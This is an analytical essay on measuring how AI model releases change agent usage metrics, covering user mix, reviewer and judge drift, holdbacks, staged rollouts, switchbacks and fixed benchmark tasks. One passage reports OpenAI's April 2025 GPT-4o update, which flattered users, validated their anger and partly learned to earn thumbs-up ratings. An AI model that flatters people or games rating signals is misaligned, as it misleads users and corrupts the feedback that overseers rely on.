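Individual users' messages became only 6% to 10% more complex, and their task completion rose by only 0% to 2%. Both changes were about three times as large across the whole population, mainly because new users differed from earlier ones. For example, simple factual lookups fell from 62.4% of tasks in the first ten days to 49.2% in the last ten.

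The newcomers in the constructed example are light users, but Copilot's population became more like its most active users over time. An analyst can't assume that growth always lowers an average. Copilot in 2024 was a chatbot, so the finding that individual behavior changed little may not apply to coding agents, whose abilities have changed much faster.

Weighting can hide a change in users too. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) found that people who joined later typically sent longer inputs than earlier users, yet the distribution of input lengths was stable from month to month. The monthly figures count every request, so heavy users dominate them, whereas the cohort figures count each user once. Tokens per request and the length of the typical user's requests can therefore show different trends over the same months.

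### Experience and success on Claude

Anthropic's March 2026 report found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier had successful conversations about 5 percentage points more often than newer users. Experienced users bring different tasks to Claude, so Anthropic also compared the two groups within the same narrow task, such as financial analysis of a specific company. The gap shrank to about 3 points, which suggests that the choice of tasks accounts for roughly two fifths of it. When Anthropic also controlled for the model, the purpose of the conversation and the user's country, the gap rose to about 4 points.

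Anthropic offers learning by doing as one explanation for the remaining gap, but acknowledges two others. Early adopters may be more technical, and people who had little success with Claude may have left before the sample began. The sample covers one week in February, so the analysis compares different people and can't track how any of them changed over time.

I doubt that learning explains most of the gap, because Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot study found that people who became heavy users already behaved differently in their early conversations. However, the two studies measure different things, since a user can have an old account and rarely use it.

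For attribution, the size of the gap in success rate between experienced and less experienced users matters more than its cause. If the gap is 5 points and the share of experienced users falls from 60% to 40%, the overall success rate drops by 1 point even if the model hasn't changed. Averaging over weekdays and weekends adds a smaller, recurring version of the same problem.

The tasks changed as well. Anthropic values each task at the average hourly wage of the US workers who do it. The average for Claude.ai, the chat product, fell from $49.3 in November 2025 to $47.9 in February 2026. Anthropic attributes this mostly to an increase in simple factual questions, such as those about sports or the weather, and to coding work moving to the API, which carries much of the traffic from Claude Code. Someone who looks only at Claude.ai could conclude that people now trust Claude with easier work,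 when some of the more demanding work has only moved to another product.

### The product or the model

Anthropic used a similar decomposition to compare its products in June 2026. An AI classifier rated how much Claude decided on its own in each conversation, from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). According to Anthropic, Claude Code sessions averaged 0.37 points higher than conversations in the chat app and Cowork. About two thirds of the gap (0.25 points) came from people delegating more when they asked for the same type of output, and the rest came from a different mix of outputs.

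The median conversation that produced a blog post in chat or Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one had a single human prompt. The autonomy score was higher in Claude Code for 26 of the 31 output types.

Claude Code users also choose stronger models. Opus handled 54% of their sessions, compared with 10% of conversations in chat and Cowork. When Anthropic compared only conversations that used Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points, and it concluded that the product probably matters more than the model.

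This is good evidence that the choice of model doesn't explain the whole gap. But "the product" includes both the harness and the people who choose it. Programmers who already like to delegate may pick Claude Code, so giving it to everyone else might raise autonomy by less than 0.26. The gap is 0.11 points smaller on Sonnet than overall, but that difference can't be attributed to Opus alone, because people who choose Sonnet may bring easier work.

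Because autonomy differs between products, a change in their shares of sessions can also change the average over time. If Claude Code's share of all sessions rose from 20% to 50%, average autonomy across Anthropic's products would rise by 0.3 × 0.37, or about 0.11 points, with no new model. Such a shift is plausible, since Claude Code's user base doubled in early 2026.

### When the reviewers change

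The people who score an agent can change too. In *Reliability of AI Agents*, Zhang and Esposito (2026) studied Zara, a voice-and-video agent that conducts job interviews for the recruiting company micro1. Between March and August 2026, three human reviewers scored recordings of 2,611 real interviews against a nine-part checklist that included latency, audio quality and conversation structure. The company divided the interviews into 14 batches, about one every two weeks.

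Reviewer A scored interviews in every batch and worked alone until 21 May. Reviewer B then joined and took roughly half of each batch. On the same batches, B's overall scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Zhang and Esposito estimate that the agent improved by 0.53 standard deviations over the whole five-month period, which is less than the difference between the two reviewers.

They treat each score as the sum of the agent's reliability at the time, the reviewer's usual offset and noise. The change in the average score between two batches is then:

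change in average = change in agent + Σ (change in reviewer's share × reviewer's offset) + change in noise

The middle term is the roster effect, which is like the mix part of the Kitagawa decomposition but with reviewers in place of users. B's share rose from zero on 9 May to 43% on 10 August, so the roster effect was 0.43 × (−0.79), or −0.34. The agent improved by an estimated 0.48 over those months, but the average score rose by only 0.13.

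Over the whole period, the raw scores rose by 0.002 standard deviations a month, which is indistinguishable from no progress. Adjusted for the reviewers, they rose by 0.102 a month. A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month.

The adjustment works because A and B scored the same batches. If B had replaced A outright on 21 May, no method could have determined whether lower scores came from a stricter reviewer or a worse agent. A single correction won't work for every metric because B was 1.40 standard deviations stricter than A on latency but only 0.13 stricter on conversation structure, and it flagged critical failures less often.

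Zhang and Esposito also ran a placebo test on a model release. Zara's outside model supplier launched a new version on 23 April, but Zara kept running on the version names it already used. The agent was therefore not exposed to the release, and its scores shouldn't have changed. Its overall score rose by 0.02 standard deviations around the launch, compared with 0.20 around the 12 April update to Zara's own software.

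This weakly supports the claim that the April improvement came from the update. Each comparison uses only four batches, and two batches appear in both. When Zhang and Esposito accounted for interviews in the same batch sharing conditions, the p-value for the 12 April change rose from 0.008 to 0.29. Two more launches in July couldn't serve as placebos because they came too close to another update.

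The largest jump in the adjusted scores came in the 1 June batch, which scored 0.34 standard deviations higher than the previous batch, seven weeks after the last logged update to the live product. Zhang and Esposito suggest that the April update may have taken time to show its full effect, that someone may have changed a setting outside the code repository, or that the supplier may have altered a model without renaming it. The job applicants also changed, with the share of interviews for software jobs rising from 17% in March to 27% in May.

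The adjustment may explain a small part of the jump. It uses a fixed gap of 0.79 between A and the stricter B, but the gap was only 0.66 on 21 May and 0.53 on 1 June. By my calculation, this inflates the June jump by about 0.07, leaving most of it unexplained. A regression that allowed breaks only on the logged update dates would have missed the jump or attributed it to the wrong update.

Zhang and Esposito's method can't detect a change in standards if both reviewers change in the same way. If A and B both became more forgiving over the summer, the agent would appear to improve. The recordings also contain no information about the applicants or their internet connections, so the adjusted trend could partly reflect easier interviews. Support tickets provide a check that doesn't depend on the reviewers. From May to September, complaints about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to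 complaints about technical problems. This supports the direction of the trend but not its size, since most people who have a bad interview may never file a ticket.

### AI judges that change version

Zhang and Esposito conclude that "a judge version is a rater". Companies often use an AI model to score their agents' work, and upgrading that model in effect replaces every reviewer at once.

Changing the version of a grading model can shift scores substantially. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000, and all five version changes it studied shifted the average score. Moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. A school that made the same Sonnet upgrade between two terms would see its students' scores fall sharply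 even if they wrote just as well as before.

The usual test of a judge model, its correlation with human scores, is a poor way to detect a shift in the judge's scores between versions. All 12 models had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56, but their average scores differed by up to 219 points. Sunkavalli recommends having both versions score a fixed set of essays. With 20 essays, this check would detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest shift, 19 points, would take about 100 essays.

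Subtracting the average shift isn't always enough. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested upgrades on a fixed set of machine learning research proposals and found three kinds of change, each with a different remedy:

| What changed | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The starting point of the scale | Qwen 3.6 was about 0.3 standard deviations more lenient than Qwen 3.5 | Calibrate the new scores |
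| The order of the items | Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones | Score the old items again |
| The ability to tell items apart | Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of proposals the same score | Don't use the new judge |

One proposed check uses about 200 calls on a fixed sample to find out which kind of change has occurred. The estimated size of the change can still be wrong. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the 48 sample proposals, but 0.73 stricter on the larger set.

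These methods assume that the company knows its judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) presents a way to detect changes the company doesn't know about. The current judge regularly scores a fixed set of human-labeled items. Changes in the agent can't affect these items, so a change in their scores must come from the judge. In Li's tests, this method detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A common alternative, running a significance test each time a new score arrives, raised a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed.

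Li's method has a weakness that matters for model releases. If the judge and the agent seem to change at about the same time, it blames the judge. An AI company may well move its agent and its judge to the same new model on the same day. The way to separate the two effects is to save sessions from both periods and have both judges score them, as in this invented example:

| | Old judge | New judge |
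|---|---|---|
| Sessions with the old agent model | 70 | 61 |
| Sessions with the new agent model | 73 | 64 |

The published score would fall from 70 to 64 even though both judges rate the new agent model 3 points higher, because the new judge is 9 points stricter. If the judges disagreed about the size of the improvement, the new judge would be weighing some qualities differently, and no single correction would be right.

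### Classifiers and logging definitions

Classifiers that sort conversations by topic, success or autonomy have the same problem as judges. Anthropic's June 2026 report introduced a new classifier for the type of output. To extend the classifier's results back to 2025, Anthropic would have to run it on conversations from that year, which is possible only if the company still has them.

An unchanged classifier can also produce misleading results. Hicke and Tomlinson used GPT-4o mini to label whether users completed their tasks. When they checked the labels on a public dataset of chatbot conversations, they found many of the "incomplete" conversations had no real task, such as those where the user only said "Hi." As people stop sending test messages, the completion rate can rise even if the chatbot doesn't improve.

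Logging definitions also affect the data. According to Anthropic's March report, Claude Code splits a piece of coding work into smaller API calls, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. When coding moves from the chat product to Claude Code, one large task can therefore be recorded as several small ones.

Suppose a company counts only its main agent's tool calls, which average 40 per user, and then starts including the 10 made by subagents. The metric immediately rises by 25%. The standard remedy is to compute both versions for a few weeks and divide the new figures by 1.25 to match the old ones. This works only while subagents make the same share of calls. If a new model delegates more and subagents' calls rise from 10 to 20, the corrected figure goes from 40 to 48, although the main agent still makes 40 calls. The company can avoid this error by continuing to compute both counts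 after the release.

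## Staged rollouts, holdbacks and fixed test tasks

A company can compare an old and a new model by running both in the same weeks, either for different users or on the same test tasks, much as it can compute two versions of a metric side by side to see exactly how they differ. The analyst then doesn't have to estimate from past data or other products what would have happened without the new model.

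### Randomized holdbacks

A holdback is a randomly chosen group of users who stay on the old model while everyone else moves to the new one. Apart from chance, any gap between the groups comes from the model. In the constructed example, that gap is the true effect of 10.

To measure the price cut as well, the company can randomize the model and the price separately. In week 9, users with neither change would record 109, those with only the price cut 114, those with only the new model 119, and those with both 124. Comparing the four groups would also show whether each change increases the other's effect.

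The number of users needed depends on how much they differ from one another:

users per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ ÷ δ)² ≈ 16 × (σ ÷ δ)²

Here σ is the standard deviation between users and δ is the smallest effect worth detecting. The 1.96 sets the significance threshold at 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size δ. Suppose the average user makes 100 tool calls a week, with a standard deviation of 200 because a few people use the agent heavily. Detecting an effect of 10 calls a week then requires about 6,300 users in each group, and detecting an effect of 5 requires four times as many.

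A company that holds back 5% of its users needs about 3,300 people in the holdback group and 62,700 in the group that gets the release. Adjusting for each user's activity before the release can reduce these numbers. If earlier use has a correlation of 0.7 with later use, the adjustment removes 49% of the variance, and a holdback group of about 1,700 is enough.

The comparison gets weaker when people can choose their own model. If a fifth of the users given the new model switch back, a gap of 10 shrinks to 8. Excluding those users would undo the randomization, because people who switch back probably differ from the rest. Dividing 8 by the 80% who stayed gives 10, the effect on those who kept the new model. The company can limit switching by randomizing the default setting, which people rarely change. After Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort in March 2026, it added several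 notices about the setting, but most users kept the new default.

Changes to the harness also complicate the comparison, because Anthropic adjusts Claude Code for each new model before release. Comparing against a holdback group that keeps the old harness measures the combined effect of the new model and harness. If the holdback group gets the new harness instead, the old model may do worse than before because Anthropic adapted the instructions to its successor, which would make the new model look better than it is. Measuring the two effects separately requires a third group with the old model and the new harness.

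### The GPT-4o test

Random assignment doesn't help if the metric measures the wrong thing. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an A/B test, a comparison of two versions in live use, run with a small number of users before launch. The company looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

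Some expert testers had said the model felt "slightly" off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and decided to launch because of the positive signals from users. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began a full rollback on Monday.

The test may well have correctly measured how much users liked the update, but the ratings couldn't separate useful answers from flattering ones, because a person may give a thumbs-up to either as readily. The update's training had also included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data, so the test partly measured whether the model had learned to earn the ratings that the training rewarded.

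The effect of flattery can also change over time. OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve. Small tests can miss rare harms. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a harm that affects one user in 10,000 would reach 50,000 of them, but a test with 10,000 users would include about one case.

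OpenAI also suspects the problem came from a combination of several changes that had each looked beneficial. Testing each change separately can't detect this, so the combined version needs its own test. OpenAI didn't publish how many users the test included, how long it ran or how large the effects were, so outsiders can't tell whether a longer or larger test would have caught the problem.

### Staged rollouts and growing effects

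Many companies release a product in stages, and customers still waiting for it can serve as a temporary comparison group. The standard analysis is difference-in-differences, usually run as a two-way fixed effects regression that estimates a baseline for each group and each week, plus a single effect for the release. This works if the effect is constant but can fail badly if it grows as people learn to use the model.

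Suppose tool calls per user would stay at 100 without the release. The new model adds 4 in a group's first week, 8 in its second, 12 in its third and 16 in its fourth. Group A gets the model in week 9, group B in week 11 and group C in week 13:

| Week | Group A | Group B | Group C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 104 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 108 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 112 | 104 | 100 |
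| 12 | 116 | 108 | 100 |

Running the regression on groups A and B for weeks 7 to 12 gives an effect of 2, but the true effect, averaged over every week in which a group had the new model, is 8.7. The regression is wrong because it uses A as a comparison for B after A already has the model. Between weeks 9–10 and weeks 11–12, B's use rises by 6 on average and A's by 8, so the model seems to lower B's use by 2. The regression averages this −2 with the correct estimate of 6 for A's first two weeks with the model.

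Callaway and Sant'Anna, in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group in each period. One version of their method compares each group only with groups that don't have the new model yet:

effect on group g in week t = (change in g since its last week on the old model) − (change in the waiting groups over the same weeks)

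For group B in week 12 this is (108 − 100) − (100 − 100) = 8, and for group A it is 16. Averaging the results by time since exposure then recovers the pattern of 4, 8, 12 and 16, though the last two figures come from group A alone. Free programs do the calculation, including the `did` package in R and `csdid` in Stata, according to *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021).

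Borusyak and colleagues developed a related method called imputation. It estimates the group and week baselines using only data from before each group got the model, then predicts what each group would have recorded without it. *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) explains that Callaway and Sant'Anna's method also amounts to filling in a missing value, by adding the average change in the comparison groups to the group's figure in a single base period. Imputation uses all the earlier weeks, so one noisy week before the release distorts the estimate less. But it depends more on the groups having moved in parallel throughout that time.

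Neither method can estimate the effect once every group has the new model, because no group without it is left for comparison. In the example, the estimates stop after week 12. Without group C, they would stop after week 10. A company that completes its rollout in a month can therefore measure at most about a month of effects.

Both methods also assume that the groups would have followed parallel trends without the release and didn't react to it in advance. Companies often start with their own staff or with volunteers, who may already be increasing their use. Randomizing the rollout order fixes this. Customers who know their release date may postpone big jobs until then, and keeping each group's date private helps with this.

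### Cursor's agent as the default

When a company changes a product for many customers at once, the comparison group has to be companies that don't use it. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied what happened when Cursor, a code editor, made its AI agent the default. LeadDev's *New study suggests major productivity boost when using Cursor's coding agent* (2025) reports that companies with the agent as the default merged 39% more pull requests (proposed code changes that a team reviews before accepting). The estimate compares 24 organizations that used Cursor with eight similar ones that didn't. Accepted changes weren't significantly more likely to be reversed soon afterward, so the extra output doesn't seem to have come from careless work.

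A change of default is useful for attribution because customers don't choose its date. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) compares GitHub projects that adopted Cursor with matched projects that didn't. Matching makes the two groups more alike, but each project's developers chose when to adopt Cursor, and some may have done so because they were about to start a burst of work.

Sarkar's comparison with companies that didn't have Cursor removes the effects of holidays and of growth that both groups share. It doesn't remove the effect of new models that Cursor added around the same time, because the comparison companies didn't get those through the product. The 39% may therefore include some effect of better models as well as of the new default. The comparison companies could also have been using other AI tools, in which case the estimate would understate the effect of having an agent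 compared with having none.

The small comparison group also limits precision. If the growth in companies' output varied with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the margin of error with 24 Cursor customers and eight comparison companies would be about 24 points either way. Adding a hundred Cursor customers would only reduce it to about 22, because most of the uncertainty comes from the comparison group. In *Better AI models enable more ambitious work*, Melas-Kyriazi describes later research with Sarkar that covers 500 companies and the releases of two new models, which are a different kind of change.

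### Switchback experiments

A switchback experiment alternates the old and new versions for everyone, for example by running one model on some days and the other on the rest. It is useful when users affect each other, because everyone is on the same version at any time. Its main weakness is carryover, where one period's version still affects the next.

Suppose the old model averages 100 tool calls a day and the new one 110, but half of each day's effect comes from the model that ran the day before, because people are still finishing the jobs they started. If the company switches models every day, every day averages 105 calls, so the estimated effect is zero. With three-day blocks, the new model averages 108.3 and the old one 101.7, so the estimate is 6.7. Dropping the first day of each block, known as a burn-in period, gives the correct estimate of 10 but discards a third of the data.

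*Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (Hu and Wager, 2022) analyzes systems in which carryover fades at a steady rate. With a standard design, carryover slows the rate at which error shrinks from T^(−1/2) to T^(−1/3), where T is the length of the experiment, so halving the error takes an experiment eight times as long instead of four. Well-chosen burn-in periods bring the rate almost back to T^(−1/2).

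Hourly logs make these experiments look larger than they are. A company that switches models every three days for twelve weeks collects 2,016 hours of data but makes only 28 assignments. *Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) proposes a test for this situation. It reassigns only stretches of time that had the same version throughout and leaves out periods that carryover could have affected. The test controls the rate of false positives even in small samples, provided the analyst is right about how long carryover lasts. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) describes how to estimate the duration of carryover by running a series of experiments.

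Companies often run other experiments alongside the main one. *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024) includes these in its analysis and gives a condition under which the effects of all the experiments add together. That condition would fail if, for example, a new approval screen made people delegate more only on days when they had the new model.

Carryover is likely to be substantial for a coding agent, since a conversation can last for days and people's habits change slowly. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments* (2024) lists significant carryover, high switching costs and rapidly changing systems as cases where a switchback design may be unsuitable, and all three apply here. Switchbacks are better suited to questions about server load, or to automated jobs that start fresh every night.

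### Pinned model versions

Developers who call a model through an API can often request a dated snapshot instead of the latest version. Those who pin their version this way keep the old model after a release and can serve as a comparison group. Like others who stay on an old model, they tend to have stable work. If their use was already growing more slowly than everyone else's, the comparison would make the new model look better than it is.

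Pinning a model version also avoids the updates that companies make without changing a model's name. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of several, had no new name or advance announcement, so an analyst who looked only at a list of model releases would have missed it.

An API's behavior can change while the model's name stays the same. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) requested a single token every hour for more than four months from 189 API endpoints, run by ten providers. It recorded the probabilities that each model assigned to possible tokens, which shift when the model or the software running it changes. The analysis flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints and detected none at the other 85%. Nobody outside the providers knows how many of the 37 were real. The researchers report asking two providers, Lambda and Nebius AI. Neither would share details, but Nebius said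 that it makes changes regularly.

A change in output from one day to the next is weaker evidence. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a database function written by Claude Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a security test the next. The paper suggests that the provider had silently changed its infrastructure. But models can give different answers to the same request, so one failure could easily be chance.

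A customer who pins the model usually still gets updates to the harness, which changes much more often than the model. In *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues counted 12.4 releases a week for Codex and 10.0 for Qwen Code, Alibaba's coding agent, compared with 0.8 for the code editor VS Code.

They also measured the effect of these updates by keeping the model fixed. They ran 35 successive versions of Qwen Code on 50 bug-fixing tasks, twice each, with the same copy of a Qwen model on their own server. The share of bugs fixed did not improve significantly, but later versions used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. In deployment data, a rise like this would look as if people were giving the agent longer jobs or a new model were working more independently.

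The evidence on tool calls is stronger than the evidence on success. If an agent solves about half of its tasks, comparing two versions with 100 attempts each gives a margin of error of up to about 14 percentage points, so a modest improvement could go unnoticed. Each attempt also had a ten-minute limit, so a later version that took more steps might have run out of time on bugs it could have fixed.

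### Fixed test tasks

Running the same tasks every day removes the effects of users, seasons and prices, so the results describe the agent rather than how people use it. MarginLab publishes a daily test of Claude Code on 50 programming tasks from the SWE-Bench Pro benchmark. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, MarginLab runs them in the actual Claude Code program, so the results also reflect changes to the harness.

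MarginLab counts a change as significant at the 5% level if the pass rate moves by 13.8 points in a day, 4.8 points over a week of 350 attempts, or 2.3 points over a month of 1,400. About one day in 20 will pass the daily threshold when nothing has changed, so the chance of at least one false alarm over 30 days is 79%. *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* points out that even small error rates lead to frequent alerts when a system repeats such tests.

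These thresholds are also too large to catch many real faults. Claude Code's brevity instruction, which lowered scores by 3%, was in place for four days, long enough for about 200 attempts, which could reveal a drop of about 7 points or more. Some faults never appear in this kind of test. The bug that erased Claude's reasoning affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and automated tests normally don't pause that long.

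AI Stupid Level, a website that tests models on fixed tasks, publishes its measured false-alarm rate. Its method, which AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* sets out in full, adds up small declines over many days instead of judging each day separately:

total today = total yesterday + (average score so far − today's score − 0.01)

Scores run from 0 to 1, and for coding and reasoning the alarm goes off when the total rises 0.30 above its lowest point. If a model's score falls from 0.80 to 0.75, the total grows by about 0.04 a day and triggers the alarm after eight days. Random ups and downs mostly cancel out. The website tested the method on simulated scores, 400 times for each combination of noise and decline:

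| Daily noise (points) | 3-point drop found within 30 days | Median delay | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 91% | 18 days | 0 in 44,000 days |
| 3 | 88% | 15 days | 1 in about 4,400 days |
| 5 | 84% | 11 days | 1 in about 180 days |

The false-alarm rate depends heavily on the noise. Tool-use tests are noisier than the others, so the website applies a stricter rule to them, which catches a 3-point drop less than half the time. False alarms also add up across detectors. If each of the 75 detectors averaged one false alarm every 4,400 days, there would be one about every two months overall. As of 8 November 2026, none had fired, according to AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*. This is good evidence against large, lasting declines that began after the detectors were ready, but the method misses drops of about 2 points or less.

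The website also has a faster hourly test. Until September 2026, this test reported an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10%, without checking for statistical significance. The website later retracted all 446 incidents. The test now requires a fall of at least 12 points and a p-value below 0.01. When the website inserted 22 artificial collapses from 100 to 50 into past data, the new rule detected all of them, with a median delay of four hours.

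AI Stupid Level tests models through their APIs, not through Claude Code or Codex, so changes to those harnesses don't affect its scores. Comparing its scores with MarginLab's would therefore help separate harness faults from model faults, as comparing Claude Code with the API did in spring 2026.

Test scores can jump for the same mix of reasons as usage data. *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days* reports that Claude Code's pass rate was about 54% with Opus 4.6 and 65% with Opus 4.7, and calls the 11-point gain a real improvement in the model. But Anthropic also raised the default reasoning effort on the day it released Opus 4.7, and the article's Opus 4.7 baseline covers the first 14 days after release, including the four days of the brevity instruction. The gain therefore reflects the combined effect of the new model, the higher reasoning effort and the brevity instruction.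 Brown, who wrote the article, sells access to several competing models and has a commercial interest in showing that their quality drifts.

The tasks can be faulty too. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro tasks are broken, for example because the tests demand details that the instructions never mention. If an agent can't pass those tasks, a 10-point drop on the others lowers its overall score by only 7 points. MarginLab uses a curated subset, which may contain fewer broken tasks. Fixed tasks also become too easy. In September 2026, AI Stupid Level retired eight that models were passing 99% to 100% of the time. Scores from before and after a replacement aren't directly comparable, so the website records which version of the tests produced each score and restarts its detectors after a change.

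A jump in benchmark scores may overstate the gain that users experience. METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, had maintainers of software projects judge patches written by models. The maintainers would have rejected many patches that passed the automated tests. METR also found suggestive evidence that the maintainers' acceptance rates were improving more slowly than test scores.

Fixed tasks are most informative when combined with deployment data. Suppose that after a release, tool calls per task rise by 10% on fixed tasks and tool calls per request rise by 25% among real users. If the test tasks resemble real work, the agent's behavior accounts for a factor of 1.10. The remaining factor of 1.25 ÷ 1.10, or about 1.14, comes from changes in what people ask for, which could include harder jobs they now trust the agent to do.

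### Interference, novelty and cost

Colleagues share tools and habits, so a holdback user may learn new ways of working from a teammate who has the new model. If this adds 3 tool calls to the holdback group's average, the measured effect falls from 10 to 7. Assigning whole teams to one model reduces the problem but requires more people, because teammates resemble each other:

increase in sample size = 1 + (team size − 1) × correlation within teams

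With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the sample must be 2.8 times as large, so the holdback group would grow from 3,300 users to about 9,200.

Shared servers can cause an error in the other direction. If the new model attracts so much use that everyone's requests slow down, the holdback group may make 4 fewer tool calls than it would have without the release. The measured effect would then be 14 calls when the true effect on users with the new model is 10. Giving each group its own servers avoids this, but the new model then runs under conditions that most customers won't have.

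Early curiosity about a new model can fade, and users can take weeks to learn what it can do. Randomly staggering start dates helps separate these changes from calendar effects. Suppose that in week 5, users who got the model that week are 15 above the holdback group on some measure, and those who got it in week 1 are 10 above. Both groups are measured in the same week, so the difference of 5 comes from how long they have had the model. A two-week holdback would miss the lower figure.

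Longer holdbacks cost more because the company has to keep running the old model, and customers who know that others have a better one may complain or leave. Companies are therefore under pressure to end these experiments early, but once the last users have moved to the new model, there is no comparison group for measuring its later effects. Anthropic has promised soak periods for any change that could reduce intelligence, meaning it will watch the change for some time before releasing it more widely, which would also leave more time for comparisons. If the heaviest users leave the holdback group, its average number of tool calls falls and the new model looks more effective than it is, so the analyst should count people who leave as making no tool calls.

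Outsiders can't choose which users of Claude Code or Codex get a new model, but an employer can randomize among its own staff. With 100 developers on each model and the same standard deviation of 200, it could reliably detect only an increase of about 79 tool calls a week, nearly double the average. Randomizing jobs instead of people works better. If 200 developers each list 20 jobs and the employer randomly assigns 2,000 of them to each model, it could detect a difference of about 2.2 tool calls per job, given a standard deviation of 25. This would show whether the new model takes more actions on the same work, but not whether it leads people to give the agent more work, because the developers list their jobs before they know which model they'll get.

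## Coding agents from November 2025 to February 2026

Three analyses cover the winter when many programmers handed most of their coding over to agents, and all three found increases. Anthropic measured how long Claude Code worked between stops. Cursor counted the messages that developers sent to the AI in its code editor. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) counted the pull requests that developers opened at one software company.

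A popular explanation credits two new models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Willison (2026) wrote on 4 January that they felt like an inflection point, after which agents could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. In May the software writer Martin Fowler (2026) quoted him in *November Inflection* and added that the Christmas break had reinforced the change by giving busy people time to try the new models. Both writers date GPT-5.2 to November, but OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated 11 December, so an analyst who relied on either of them would look for the model's effect at least eleven days too early.

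### The events and their dates

| Date | Event | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Opus price down by two thirds, higher usage limits, new planning mode |
| 11 December | GPT-5.2 | API price 40% above GPT-5.1's |
| 18 December | GPT-5.2-Codex | Paid Codex users got it first; Claude Code gained a link to the Chrome browser |
| 25–31 December | Doubled limits for Claude's individual subscribers | Codex limits also doubled, until 1 January |
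| January 2026 | Cowork and interactive apps in Claude | Claude Code's user base doubled between January and mid-February |
| By 9 February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Adaptive thinking, a faster mode, Super Bowl advertising |

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on 24 November, it also changed its prices, usage limits and Claude Code. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* lists a price of $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. Opus 4 had cost $15 and $75, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 arrives with Anthropic cutting prices by two thirds*. Anthropic removed the separate caps on Opus for subscribers. It raised the overall limits on the Max and Team Premium plans, giving those subscribers about as many Opus tokens as they previously got for the smaller Sonnet model. Someone who had saved Opus for hard problems could now use it all day. Claude Code's planning mode began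 to ask clarifying questions before starting work. Because a question ends a turn in Anthropic's definition, this change could directly affect turn duration.

Google Cloud confirms that Claude Opus 4.5 was released on 24 November, but the model's full API name ends in 20251101. A script that took the date from the name would put the break 23 days early. Willison (2025) notes in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult* that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and Google's Gemini 3 had both come out within the previous week. In a product like Cursor, which offers models from several companies, a jump in late November could come from any of the three.

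OpenAI, by contrast, raised its API prices. GPT-5.2 cost $1.75 per million input tokens, up from $1.25, and $14 per million output tokens, up from $10, while subscription prices stayed the same. This allows a rough check on the effect of price. If API customers' use rose after both releases, cheaper tokens can't fully explain the increase.

OpenAI made GPT‑5.2‑Codex, the version of GPT‑5.2 for coding agents, available to paid Codex users on 18 December 2025 and planned to give API customers access some weeks later (*Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex*, 2025). API customers could therefore serve as a comparison group, but only over the Christmas period. Also on 18 December, Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome Release Notes* announced that Claude Code could test its work in the browser, which probably added tool calls and time to some turns.

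From 25 to 31 December, Anthropic doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for Pro and Max subscribers, including in Claude Code, and reset everyone's weekly count at the start (*Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion*, 2025). Team and Enterprise customers got neither. The promotion began at midnight UTC, which was still the evening of 24 December in the United States. Geo News' *AI coding assistant Codex and Claude's usage limits increased amid Christmas holiday* reports that OpenAI doubled Codex limits until 1 January.

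Anthropic could separate the effect of the holiday from that of the doubled usage limits fairly well. The weekend of 3–4 January is a reasonable comparison for 27–28 December, because many people were still off work but the normal limits applied again. Subscribers who never came near their limits make a good placebo group, because doubling the limits shouldn't change what they do.

The January dates are less certain. The newsletter writer Linas dates the launch of interactive apps in Claude to 26 January, while the changelog Claude for Operators gives 27 January. The one-day difference would matter when comparing the day before the launch with the day after, but not in a weekly chart.

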